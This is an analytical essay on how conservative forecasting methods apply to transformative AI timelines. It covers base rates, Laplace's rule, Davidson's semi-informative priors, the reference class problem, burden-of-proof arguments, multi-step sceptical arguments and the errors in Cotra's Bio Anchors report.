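Reliance on base rates does produce a number. In the past 200 years, or 20 decades, the world economy has never had a decade of 30% annual growth. A simple formula for events that have never happened, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance that the next trial will be the first success after n failures:

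1 / (n + 2) = 1 / (20 + 2) ≈ 4.5%

A more elaborate calculation of this type, which Karnofsky cites, uses how long people have been trying to build AGI and how much effort they have put in. As of 2021, it gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. AGI is a different milestone, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both are low but not negligible. Neither uses METR's data. A base rate is supposed to be a starting point, so the rule does not require a forecaster to stop there and ignore that evidence.

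Deferring to experts leads to different forecasts depending on which experts one chooses. The economists in the survey that Schubert discusses expected only modest growth even with rapid AI progress, so they would presumably not forecast transformative AI. Leaders of AI companies tend to expect much more, at least of the technology. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would almost certainly amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030, with profound economic consequences. Amodei knows more about the models than the economists do but less about growth, and his company sells the technology. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that no field of experts was devoted to forecasting transformative AI, so there was no expert consensus to follow or defy.

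A preference for normal-sounding forecasts clearly rules out radical ones, but what sounds normal changes. Ord describes an observation by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, about what people meant by short and long timelines. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline was something like 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI arriving within 30 years, if it arrived this century at all. Many advocates of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. A forecast that once sounded radical now sounds restrained, so anyone who preferred normal-sounding forecasts would have changed theirs as opinion shifted, whether or not they had looked at the evidence.

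Different conservative rules, applied to the same facts, gave a yes, several noes, a probability of about 5% and a refusal to answer. "Be conservative" therefore becomes a forecast only after the forecaster has chosen a rule, chosen a trend, reference class or group of experts to go with it, and said what to do when the rules conflict.

### Forecasts from people who have no stable probability

Deferring to experts in a survey assumes that their answers express what they believe. Bensinger cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI having an "extremely bad" long-term effect, such as human extinction. He found this hard to reconcile with how calmly the field discussed AI. Only 738 of about 4,271 researchers replied, roughly 17%, and part of the explanation may be that worried researchers were more willing to take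 part.

Violet Hour thought that many researchers have no stable probability for extinction caused by AI. They will give a number in a survey, but it does not describe a belief that they hold and act on. They do not normally consider this outcome because they see too little evidence for it. On this account, conservative researchers exclude a hypothesis before they assign it a probability.

If that is right, evidence will change these researchers' minds less than Bayes' rule implies, because they have no prior to update. It would also be a mistake to treat the average of their answers as the field's considered opinion. Violet Hour did not test the claim directly, but if it is true, answers should vary with the wording of the question, and some do. Bouchard mentions a survey result that changed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the question's wording.

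The claim is more plausible for extinction than for most timeline questions. By late 2026, a researcher asked when AI will write nearly all of a company's code can draw on daily experience and probably already has an opinion. Questions about 30% growth or the end of all human employment are further from that experience, so answers to them may be less stable.

Chappell argues that refusing to put a number on a possibility effectively gives it no weight. A researcher who has never considered whether AI might transform the economy within ten years will still choose projects, train students and save for retirement, probably as if the chance were zero. To reach such people, Violet Hour advised using arguments with a firmer empirical basis, or openly discussing the advantages and disadvantages of a conservative epistemology.

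## Base rates and the choice of reference class

Forecasters with no settled opinion about transformative AI can take a starting probability from history. The conservative argument for doing so has four steps:

- Changes as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution are very rare.
- AI belongs with the technologies of the past, almost all of which changed the world much less than that.
- Without strong evidence to the contrary, people should expect a new case to turn out like most comparable past cases.
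- So the probability that AI will transform the world in any given decade is low.

Few people would dispute that transformative changes are rare. It is harder to say which past cases are comparable and how low the probability should be. One simple formula puts the chance of such a change in the next ten years at about 0.1% to 12%, depending on how forecasters count.

### Base rates in ordinary projects

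The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out, so they underestimate costs, delays and risks. Kahneman had seen this happen in a team he led in Israel, which was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Its members guessed that they would need about two more years, but they took eight. After hearing the guesses, Kahneman had asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this all along but had still guessed about two years, like everyone else.

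Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this idea into a planning procedure. He and his colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects and found average overruns of about 45% for railways and 20% for roads. Planners using the procedure collect similar finished projects, look at how far each went over budget, and raise their own estimate to match. For Edinburgh's tram line in 2004, this raised the budget from £320 million to about £400 million, which was supposed to give an 80% chance of avoiding an overrun. The line opened in 2014 at a cost of £776 million, so the adjustment was in the right direction but much too small.

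Railways suit this method well. Hundreds have been finished and their costs are known, and the optimism that sent earlier projects over budget still affects planners today. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only two economic transformations of their scale, and they happened thousands of years apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, quoted someone who thought forecasters have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities once it reaches human level). Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since past cases are most useful when there are many of them.

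### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. He used it for the opposite case, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow given that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance is equally likely. This is equivalent to starting with two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. After n real failures and no real successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

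To find the chance of going m more trials without success, multiply the chances of failing on each one:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

The chance of at least one success in those m trials is whatever remains:

m / (n + m + 1)

Historians usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt to build transformative AI, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. If the count starts with the invention of agriculture some 10,000 years ago, the chance is 10/10,011, or about 0.1%. Changing only the starting date changes the estimate by a factor of more than 100.

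Neither figure is believable. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that a forecaster who applied Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have started much lower. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. It would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. An estimate that starts much too high is still too high after 70 failures. The figure based on counting from the start of agriculture is too low, because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as no less likely to produce AI than 2026.

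### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded research on AI risk. He asked what probability someone should give to AGI arriving by a certain year if they had been in isolation since 1956 and received only a yearly update on the resources going into AI research and on whether anyone had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

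Davidson kept Laplace's approach but replaced the 50% chance of success on the first trial with something more realistic. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then in his preferred version of the model it falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures, and the chance of success in the next m years is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice was 300, which implies that, as of 1956, AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years. He counted 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was 16/379, or about 4%.

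To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes. The last column of this table applies his formula to the ten years after 2026.

| Reference class | Davidson's chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build | 1/300 (conservative), 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6%, 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
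| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant class. He listed 11 such achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years. But the list leaves out fields that failed, so his conservative estimate of the chance of success is much lower than a 75-year median would suggest. He checked the method against the technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020. If ten fields are each trying to build something transformative and the method gives all of them a good chance, it predicts far more transformations than anyone expects.

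The mathematical conjectures had the best data but, in Davidson's opinion, the least relevance. Their base rate of 1/170 a year also comes from a time when only people worked on these problems, and there is little reason to expect it to hold now that AI works on them too.

Six more years without AGI have only slightly lowered Davidson's estimate of the chance of success in the next year. With N at 300, it was 1/364 at the end of 2020 and is 1/370 at the end of 2026. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 has fallen more, from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because ten years remain instead of sixteen. Someone who expected AGI to take around 300 years learns little from 70 years without it. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. A forecaster who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 would have to believe that, even before research began,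 it looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

He could also change how quickly failures reduce the estimate. If the first-year chance is 1/100, 50 years of failure lower the yearly chance to 1/150 in his preferred version and to 1/600 in a version that responds ten times as strongly. He thought the drop to 1/600 was far too large, because 50 years of failure would not be very surprising if the chance were 1/100 a year.

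### Counting effort instead of years

Years may be the wrong thing to count, because some contain much more research than others. In a second version of the model, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He estimated that the field was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so it had more trials each year than a typical field. This raised the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

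Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to train a single AI system raised the estimate to about 15%. Davidson then combined the three versions with equal weights, which he chose by intuition, and reserved some probability for AGI being impossible. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

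The passing years matter more in the computing version, because a tenfold increase in computing power counts as about 231 trials whether it takes one year or ten. Davidson's cautious scenario had the most expensive training run costing $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that, so trials that Davidson had spread over 16 years were happening much sooner. Knowing this in 2021 would have been a reason to expect AGI earlier. Now that those trials have passed without producing AGI, they count as failures in the model, and its forecast for the next decade depends on how much further computing power can grow.

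Adjusting for effort also fixes most of the problem with starting the count in ancient times. If all years count equally, starting in 5000 BC gives only about a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, almost regardless of N. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so Davidson tried weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years, and his central estimate fell only to about 3%. Even Laplace's rule, which starts out overoptimistic, gives a 3–5% chance for the ten years after 2026 with this weighting, so the figure of 0.1% comes more from treating ancient and modern years alike than from starting the count early.

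One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's model, called the method "useless" because it makes no sense to speak of a first trial at building AGI. Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, yet his model puts the yearly chance highest at the start. To see whether this mattered, he tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these, the yearly chance starts very low, then rises and overtakes the simple model's after 25 to 50 years. If both kinds of model give the same chance of success in the first century, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. The unrealistic start therefore makes only a modest difference to forecasts for the present.

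A bigger limitation of the model is that the person in isolation learns nothing about what AI can do except that there was no AGI in 2026, just as there was none in 1966. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. It is no longer safe to assume they are that far away, now that Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Davidson always meant his figure as a starting point, and a forecaster who stops at 3% in late 2026 ignores nearly everything that has happened in the field.

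### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between classes with different base rates the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major account of probability has some version of it, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which facts about the case their belief should depend on.

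Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, use a well-known puzzle as an example. A thousand people attended a rodeo, and only 10 of them paid. Ten were boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred was the only Canadian boy scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

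These figures show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make 11 people, but only 10 people paid, so someone must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Anyone who had considered only one class would have missed this. Real cases are seldom this neat, but this example is a good reason to use all the available information before deciding which class to trust.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's traditional rule is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This helps an insurer with thousands of similar customers. For transformative AI, the narrowest class is still empty, and broader classes give different probabilities. Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is smaller when people make many predictions of the same kind. If two models of hospital readmissions give different predictions for a large group of patients, the hospital can see what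 happens to those patients and correct whichever model was wrong. But this doesn't settle the probability for any one patient, and the arrival of transformative AI is a single event.

Forecasters who agree on a reference class can still disagree about how to calculate a base rate from it. For example, the class of changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions has had two members in roughly 10,000 years. If each calendar year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives the next such change a yearly chance of 3/10,002, or about 0.3% per decade. Davidson used the same two revolutions but assumed that the chance depends on how much technological progress a year contains, and got an upper limit of 1/130 a year, or about 7% per decade.

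### What could justify a choice

A good reference class contains cases that share the causes of the outcome. Flyvbjerg's railways qualify because planners' optimism and the difficulty of construction affect nearly all of them. Surface resemblance isn't enough, as an ugly example from Roth and Tolbert shows. A white woman handed the black historian John Hope Franklin her coat check at his club in Washington and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the black people at the club were attendants, but the attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin did not. Once she could see that he wore no uniform, his race was no useful evidence about whether he worked there.

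Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it has a similarly decisive feature. AI can increasingly do AI research, whereas electricity transformed industry but could not do research into better electricity. If this feedback determines how large the effects will be, the record of earlier technologies is a poor guide. If other limits matter more, such as how quickly firms reorganise, AI may belong in the same reference class as electricity. Either answer requires a theory of what causes economic transformations, so forecasters who use base rates to avoid abstract argument still need some of it to choose a reference class.

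It helps a little to check whether a reference class would have given sensible probabilities for earlier technologies. Forecasters should choose the class before working out what it implies for AI, because otherwise they can easily try several and keep the one whose answer they like best. When no class is clearly best, spreading weight over several, as Davidson did, at least shows how much the forecast depends on the choice.

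Kokotajlo complains that people use "outside view" for too many methods. He reserves "reference class" for a large set of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, most comparisons between AI and past technologies are analogies and don't deserve as much trust as Flyvbjerg's statistics. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay thought he went too far in asking people to give up the term, and that it would be enough to ask them what they meant by it. Another reader still found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns, which are roughly outside views, from arguments about mechanisms. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't make an argument from a pattern reliable, since the pattern may consist of only two revolutions.

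### Extraordinary claims and the burden of proof

Conservatives often add that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a saying Carl Sagan made famous. In terms of Bayes' rule, a lower prior requires a higher likelihood ratio to reach a given probability. To reach 50% for the next ten years, a forecaster who starts from Laplace's 12% needs a likelihood ratio of about 7. One who starts from Davidson's 2.6% needs about 37, and one who starts from the 0.1% that comes from counting since agriculture needs about 1,000. The strength of the evidence required therefore depends mostly on the choice of reference class.

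Even an ordinary report can have an enormous likelihood ratio. If a newspaper prints the winning numbers of a lottery, readers rightly believe it, although the chance of those particular numbers coming up was one in many millions. Newspapers seldom misprint the results, and a misprint would be very unlikely to produce exactly those numbers.

The lowest prior in this debate comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He considers the claim that we live at the most influential time ever, meaning the time when spending a given amount directly on doing good has the largest expected benefit. One reason people believe this is that advanced AI might soon let whoever controls it fix their values in place for the rest of history. MacAskill thinks the claim is quite unlikely. He treats people alive today as a random sample of everyone still to live.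 If a trillion trillion people are to come, the prior probability that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this calculation assumes humanity will survive. Many people who think the present is pivotal think so because humanity might soon die out. If the number of future people (or centuries), N, is uncertain, the correct prior is the average of 1/N rather than 1 divided by the average of N, because a modest chance of a short future can greatly raise the average of 1/N.

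In a 2019 draft of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. The expected future is then at least a million centuries long, so he set the prior that this century is the most influential at one in a million. But suppose that in the other 99.99% of cases civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries. The average of 1/N, where N is the number of centuries, is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Mogensen's example is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. This alone gives a prior of at least one in 77,000 that we are among the million most influential people, about 13 orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure for the same claim.

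One in 77,000 is still very low, but a forecast of transformative AI does not imply that we live at the most influential time in history. The industrial revolution transformed the world without ruling out more influential times later, and AI could do the same. MacAskill's prior therefore counts against some claims about AI's effects on the distant future, but hardly at all against a forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2040.

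### Who has to prove what

Ted Sanders, a domain expert in the sceptical group of a forecasting study on AI risk, lists things that have never happened. For example, nobody has developed AGI or superintelligence, and no technology capable of killing more than a million people has ever been cheap and easy to copy. Sceptics can point to this record, while people who expect a break with it have to explain why the future will be different. Sanders was writing about existential risk, but the argument applies equally to short timelines. He suggests that worried people rely on long theoretical arguments because they have no precedent to cite, and that they may like such arguments no more than sceptics do.

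Sanders is right that anyone who departs from a base rate should give a reason. But his list makes the record look stronger than it is, because some of the items overlap. If nobody has built AGI, then nobody has built superintelligence, so the second fact adds nothing. A record with no successes also still leaves a probability above zero. A forecast, unlike a court case, has no side that wins by default when the other fails to prove its case. In Davidson's yearly model, giving AGI a 1% chance in the ten years after 2026 amounts to believing in 1956 that it would probably take about 900 years. This may be defensible, but it is a strong claim about how hard AGI is. Sanders himself does not rely on precedent alone. When a critic accused him of merely extrapolating base rates in his own forecast, he denied it and said that doing so would be "a big blunder".

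Karnofsky considered the burden of proof in 2021 and concluded that it was not enormous. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Davidson's figures for AGI by the same years were 8%, 13% and 20%. The milestones differ slightly, but if they are treated as the same, the evidence about AI would need a likelihood ratio of about 7 to move from Davidson's figure to Karnofsky's for 2060, and about 8 for 2100. Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, where Davidson worked, so the comparison was with a colleague's prior, not an outsider's. Someone who preferred a first-year chance of 1/1000 would need considerably stronger evidence.

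Karnofsky thought there was a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century, and admitted that an argument much like MacAskill's had been his biggest source of doubt. He replied that the present is already unusual. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the very first people, and early generations have more chance to affect what follows. He thought it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century a prior of about one in a thousand. Raising that prior to 15% still takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176, and Karnofsky accepted that his claim had a burden of proof to meet.

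Another objection is that forecasts of transformative AI belong in the same class as past failed predictions about AI. Karnofsky cited a historical review that found fewer waves of excessive optimism than this objection implies. Optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and after that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s seems to have been mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial problems. That leaves one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which is too little to establish a base rate of failure.

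Karnofsky's most general reply was that some people will presumably live in the most important century, so we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a rule of always denying it would be right in every century except one. The rule is still dangerous, because its single mistake would come when a mistake matters most, and because people who follow it would not notice evidence that their century was the exception. Forecasters who start at 3% and say what would change their minds avoid this danger, unlike those who dismiss the possibility whatever the evidence.

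## Distrust of abstract and multi-step arguments

Forecasters who start from a low base rate need evidence to move away from it, and until a few years ago most of the case for transformative AI was theoretical. Conservatives have several reasons to discount such a case, and the simplest is arithmetic. Suppose an argument has six steps, each with an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are right is

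0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Someone who found every step convincing would probably feel much more than 26% sure of the conclusion. In *The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Van Gelder (2016) calls failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events a basic error of probabilistic judgement.

### Vague concepts and one-sided debates

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that the steps may also rely on concepts that don't fit the world. He was criticising high estimates of existential risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, but most of his objections apply to any long argument about AI. Many early writers on the subject pictured something like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, or a vastly improved Eurisko, an early program that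 could revise its own rules. Today's systems come from deep learning and resemble neither, so Sempere is unsure which of the old conclusions still hold.

His example from outside AI is the land value tax. Economists conclude that the tax does no damage because nobody can make more land, so taxing its value cannot discourage anyone from supplying it. The reasoning looks sound, but somebody has to measure what the land is worth, and doing so may cause damage.

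A short verbal argument can also depend on an unstated claim about numbers. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, so there would be an "intelligence explosion". Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects that an explosion requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far beyond us. Research usually gets harder as it goes on. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became about 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because firms spent far more on research. Good's conclusion therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, which nobody can work out from the meaning of "intelligence". He could still be right, since AI systems might supply enormous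 amounts of research effort themselves.

Sempere also suspects that the debate is lopsided, because a small, clever community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous and no comparable group has spent years looking for counterarguments. One of his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, which has more full-time defenders than full-time critics. People who find such arguments silly usually work on something else, so their best objections never get written. The same forecaster admitted that defenders of evolution had a similar advantage over creationists, and they were right. A one-sided debate is therefore a reason to be less confident in one's impression of who is winning, but it isn't evidence that the winning side is wrong.

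David Thorstad has a related complaint about the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, from Into AI Safety, he says that the scenario spread mostly through social media, among people who never examined its arguments closely, and that those arguments turned out to be weak. He says it is easier to persuade people online than to get them to think an issue through.

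To decide how much to discount a long argument, Sempere recommends asking how likely the model behind it is to be roughly correct, and what the probability would be if it isn't. Suppose a model implies an 80% chance of transformative AI by some date, and a forecaster thinks the model has a 50% chance of being sound and would say 10% without it. The forecaster's estimate is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. Distrusting the model moves the estimate towards what the forecaster would otherwise believe, which need not be close to zero. Sempere gave about a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be feasible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom.

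### Dependent steps and alternative routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages usually get an answer that is far too low. His main example, in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

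Silver had probably imagined the later stages as they looked in August, when a Trump victory seemed far-fetched, but a candidate who had survived four stages was much stronger. Even people who know that they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to imagine how much an early surprise would change their minds. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. Some stages also turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had counted as the sixth stage.

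These effects can be large. In the six-step example, if being right about the first step raised the chance of each later one from 80% to 95%, the chance of being right about all six would be 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or 62% instead of 26%. Separate arguments for the same conclusion also make it more likely. If three independent arguments each had a 26% chance of being right, and any one of them was enough for the conclusion, the chance that at least one was right would be about 60%.

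Yudkowsky goes too far in calling the whole approach "a doomed methodology". Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, good forecasters do it routinely, and one surprising nomination doesn't show that the resulting estimates are usually too low. Counting the routes to an outcome can also mislead, an error that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* presents as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so a long enough list can make almost anything look likely.

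Sempere sensibly concludes from this dispute that when breaking a question into steps gives a low answer, the method may be biased, or the outcome may really require several things to happen. He would give some weight to each explanation, but felt social pressure to accept only the first.

The number of steps also depends on the conclusion. Thorstad's essay for Reflective Altruism examines a claim about the distant future that has at least four parts: the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster is now very high, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for a million years or longer. A forecast of when AI will transform the economy requires none of these assumptions. Thorstad sees no reason to assume that all four together deserve even a 1% probability. Some of them overlap, so the combination is less demanding than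 four separate claims would be, but it still assumes a great deal.

### A ten-step case for scepticism

Sceptics also make long multi-step arguments. Ted Sanders, who had remarked on worried people's reliance on long theoretical arguments, co-wrote one of the longest, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). The paper uses the definition of transformative AGI from an Open Philanthropy essay contest, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It lists ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

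| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.7% |
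| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but argued that they had avoided the usual mistakes. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today, but would also face a higher risk of war. They thought that reaching even a 10% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would require unreasonably high estimates for the individual steps.

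The overall probability depends heavily on that judgement, because small changes to every step have a huge combined effect. A typical step in their list has a probability of about 58%. If it were 80%, the overall probability would be 11%, nearly 30 times higher.

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter on the paper's forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, who called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive". The commenter compared it to giving a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average, because each quantity would have to be above its own average. The right answer is one half, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, better algorithms could make up for expensive chips.

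Sanders replied that all their probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps. Conditional probabilities account for steps that make each other more likely, but not for steps that can substitute for each other. As the commenter later conceded, the paper partly allowed for substitution, because its estimate of running costs included the possibility of algorithms far more efficient than the brain.

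The 40% estimate for the step about learning speed has a different problem because it depends on when AGI arrives. Sanders agreed that slow learning would be no obstacle if AGI existed already, but said it would be one if AGI arrived in 2038, because only a few years would be left for training. The estimate therefore has to average over many possible dates, and it would rise sharply if AGI came early.

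The 0.4% estimate is low in large part because the contest's definition is so demanding. AI that could do every job at a computer but couldn't do plumbing would fail the fourth step, yet it might well change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone could accept the estimate and still expect transformative AI, as Karnofsky defines it, well before 2043.

### How Bio Anchors reached 2052

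Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report is a theoretical forecast precise enough for later readers to find where it went wrong. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra was a senior researcher, asked for it in order to learn when human-level AI might arrive, according to Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*. The calculation has four main parts:

- Estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetical operations.
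- Estimate how fast the computation available for training will grow, as companies spend more and chips get cheaper.
- Adjust for better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation. The adjusted total is called effective compute.
- For each year, find the probability that the available effective compute is enough.

The first part, which uses biological comparisons, or anchors, is the most speculative. One group starts from the computing power of the human brain and varies the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another anchor uses all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over evolution. Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. The resulting median was around 2052.

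Conservatives could reasonably object that nobody had shown a connection between these biological quantities and the cost of training an AI. Stefan Schubert had doubts of this kind about the report. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Yudkowsky, who is not a conservative about AI, argued that people cannot get good numbers by averaging guesses about something they don't understand.

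The evolutionary anchor is the easiest to mock because nematode worms account for more than 90% of its computation. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* compares the method to an economist's growth forecast that includes both the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens. Even if the two effects cancelled out, a prime minister reading the forecast would doubt the rest of it.

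### The mistake in Bio Anchors

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that removing all the anchors except the most plausible, a human brain planning over hours to days, would barely change the forecast date. Cotra's serious mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the research group Epoch AI later measured an improvement of about 3 times.

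Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which used six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months, meaning efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks than they would on transformative AI. Later research suggested a faster rate instead, because progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and faster at the frontier.

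Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, a factor of a trillion. If we simplify by assuming that effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀ g years.

| Assumption about progress | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate for algorithms (1.3 times) | 3.6 times | 22 |
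| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted (1.7 times) | about 4.7 times | 18 |
| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms (3 times) | about 8.3 times | 13 |
| Epoch AI's rates for algorithms and computation | 10.7 times | 12 |

The dates are earlier than Cotra's because spending growth slows in her full model, but the differences between the rows show the effect of each assumption. John Crox did the calculation properly in 2025, using Tom Davidson's extended version of the model, in which AI also speeds up AI research. That version gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's figures.

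The theoretical part of the report added little error, and the part that went most wrong was a measured trend. Conservatives generally prefer measured trends, but this one came from six models doing a task that was a poor guide to the systems Cotra was forecasting. The objection that errors compound also needs qualifying, because errors in random directions partly cancel. When someone multiplies five quantities, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Cotra's errors cancelled less because they mostly pointed towards slower progress.

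Her report was also too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's review. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had noticed that it treated several important rates as fixed values when they should have been ranges. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the model might depend on one or two such numbers, and had mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing.

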